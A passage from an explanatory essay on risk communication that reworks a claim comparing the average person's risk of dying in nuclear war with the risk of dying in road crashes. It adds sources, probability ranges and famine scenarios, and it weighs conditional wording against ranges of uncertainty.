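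Even so, the result slightly supports the idea that people can take in the facts about nuclear winter without responding with denial. Ingram did not test a comparison with car crashes, so the survey cannot show whether adding one would help.

### A more careful sentence

Baum's claim in Vienna was short and memorable, but it gave no source, no range and no sign that one risk comes from counting and the other from judgement. With those put back, it might read:

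Road crashes kill about 149 of every million people in the world each year, according to World Health Organization figures. Nobody can count the risk of nuclear war this way, but most researchers who have tried to estimate it put the chance of a major war at 0.1 to 1 percent a year. If such a war killed 5 percent of humanity, the average person's risk would be 50 to 500 in a million a year. If smoke from burning cities also caused a famine, and a quarter of humanity died, the risk would be 250 to 2,500 in a million. Some researchers expect much less smoke, and one of them puts the total risk at about 14 in a million.

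This still compares unrelated risks, but it also compares different estimates of the same risk, which the manual places in its top rank of comparisons. It leaves listeners to decide how much nuclear war should worry them and what governments should do about it. By the manual's standards, speakers should also state their own stake in the matter. Someone who works for an organisation that studies catastrophes, or for a laboratory that designs warheads, should say so.

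Few speakers have time for six sentences. A shorter version keeps only the conditions:

Nuclear war is more likely than a road crash to kill the average person if the chance of a major war is above 0.3 percent a year, or above 0.06 percent if the war would also cause a worldwide famine.

The first figure assumes that the war kills 5 percent of humanity, and the second that it kills 25 percent. The trouble is that the pull-quote of 2016 had a condition too, and it disappeared on the way to the subtitle. Putting the uncertainty into the numbers may be safer:

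Most estimates of the average person's risk of dying in a nuclear war are between 0.1 and 17 times the risk of dying on the road.

This would stir an audience less than Baum's version, and he wanted to convey urgency. A journalist could also quote only the figure of seventeen. But a listener who hears the whole sentence learns how little anyone knows, and that the risk may be far greater than one most people already take seriously.
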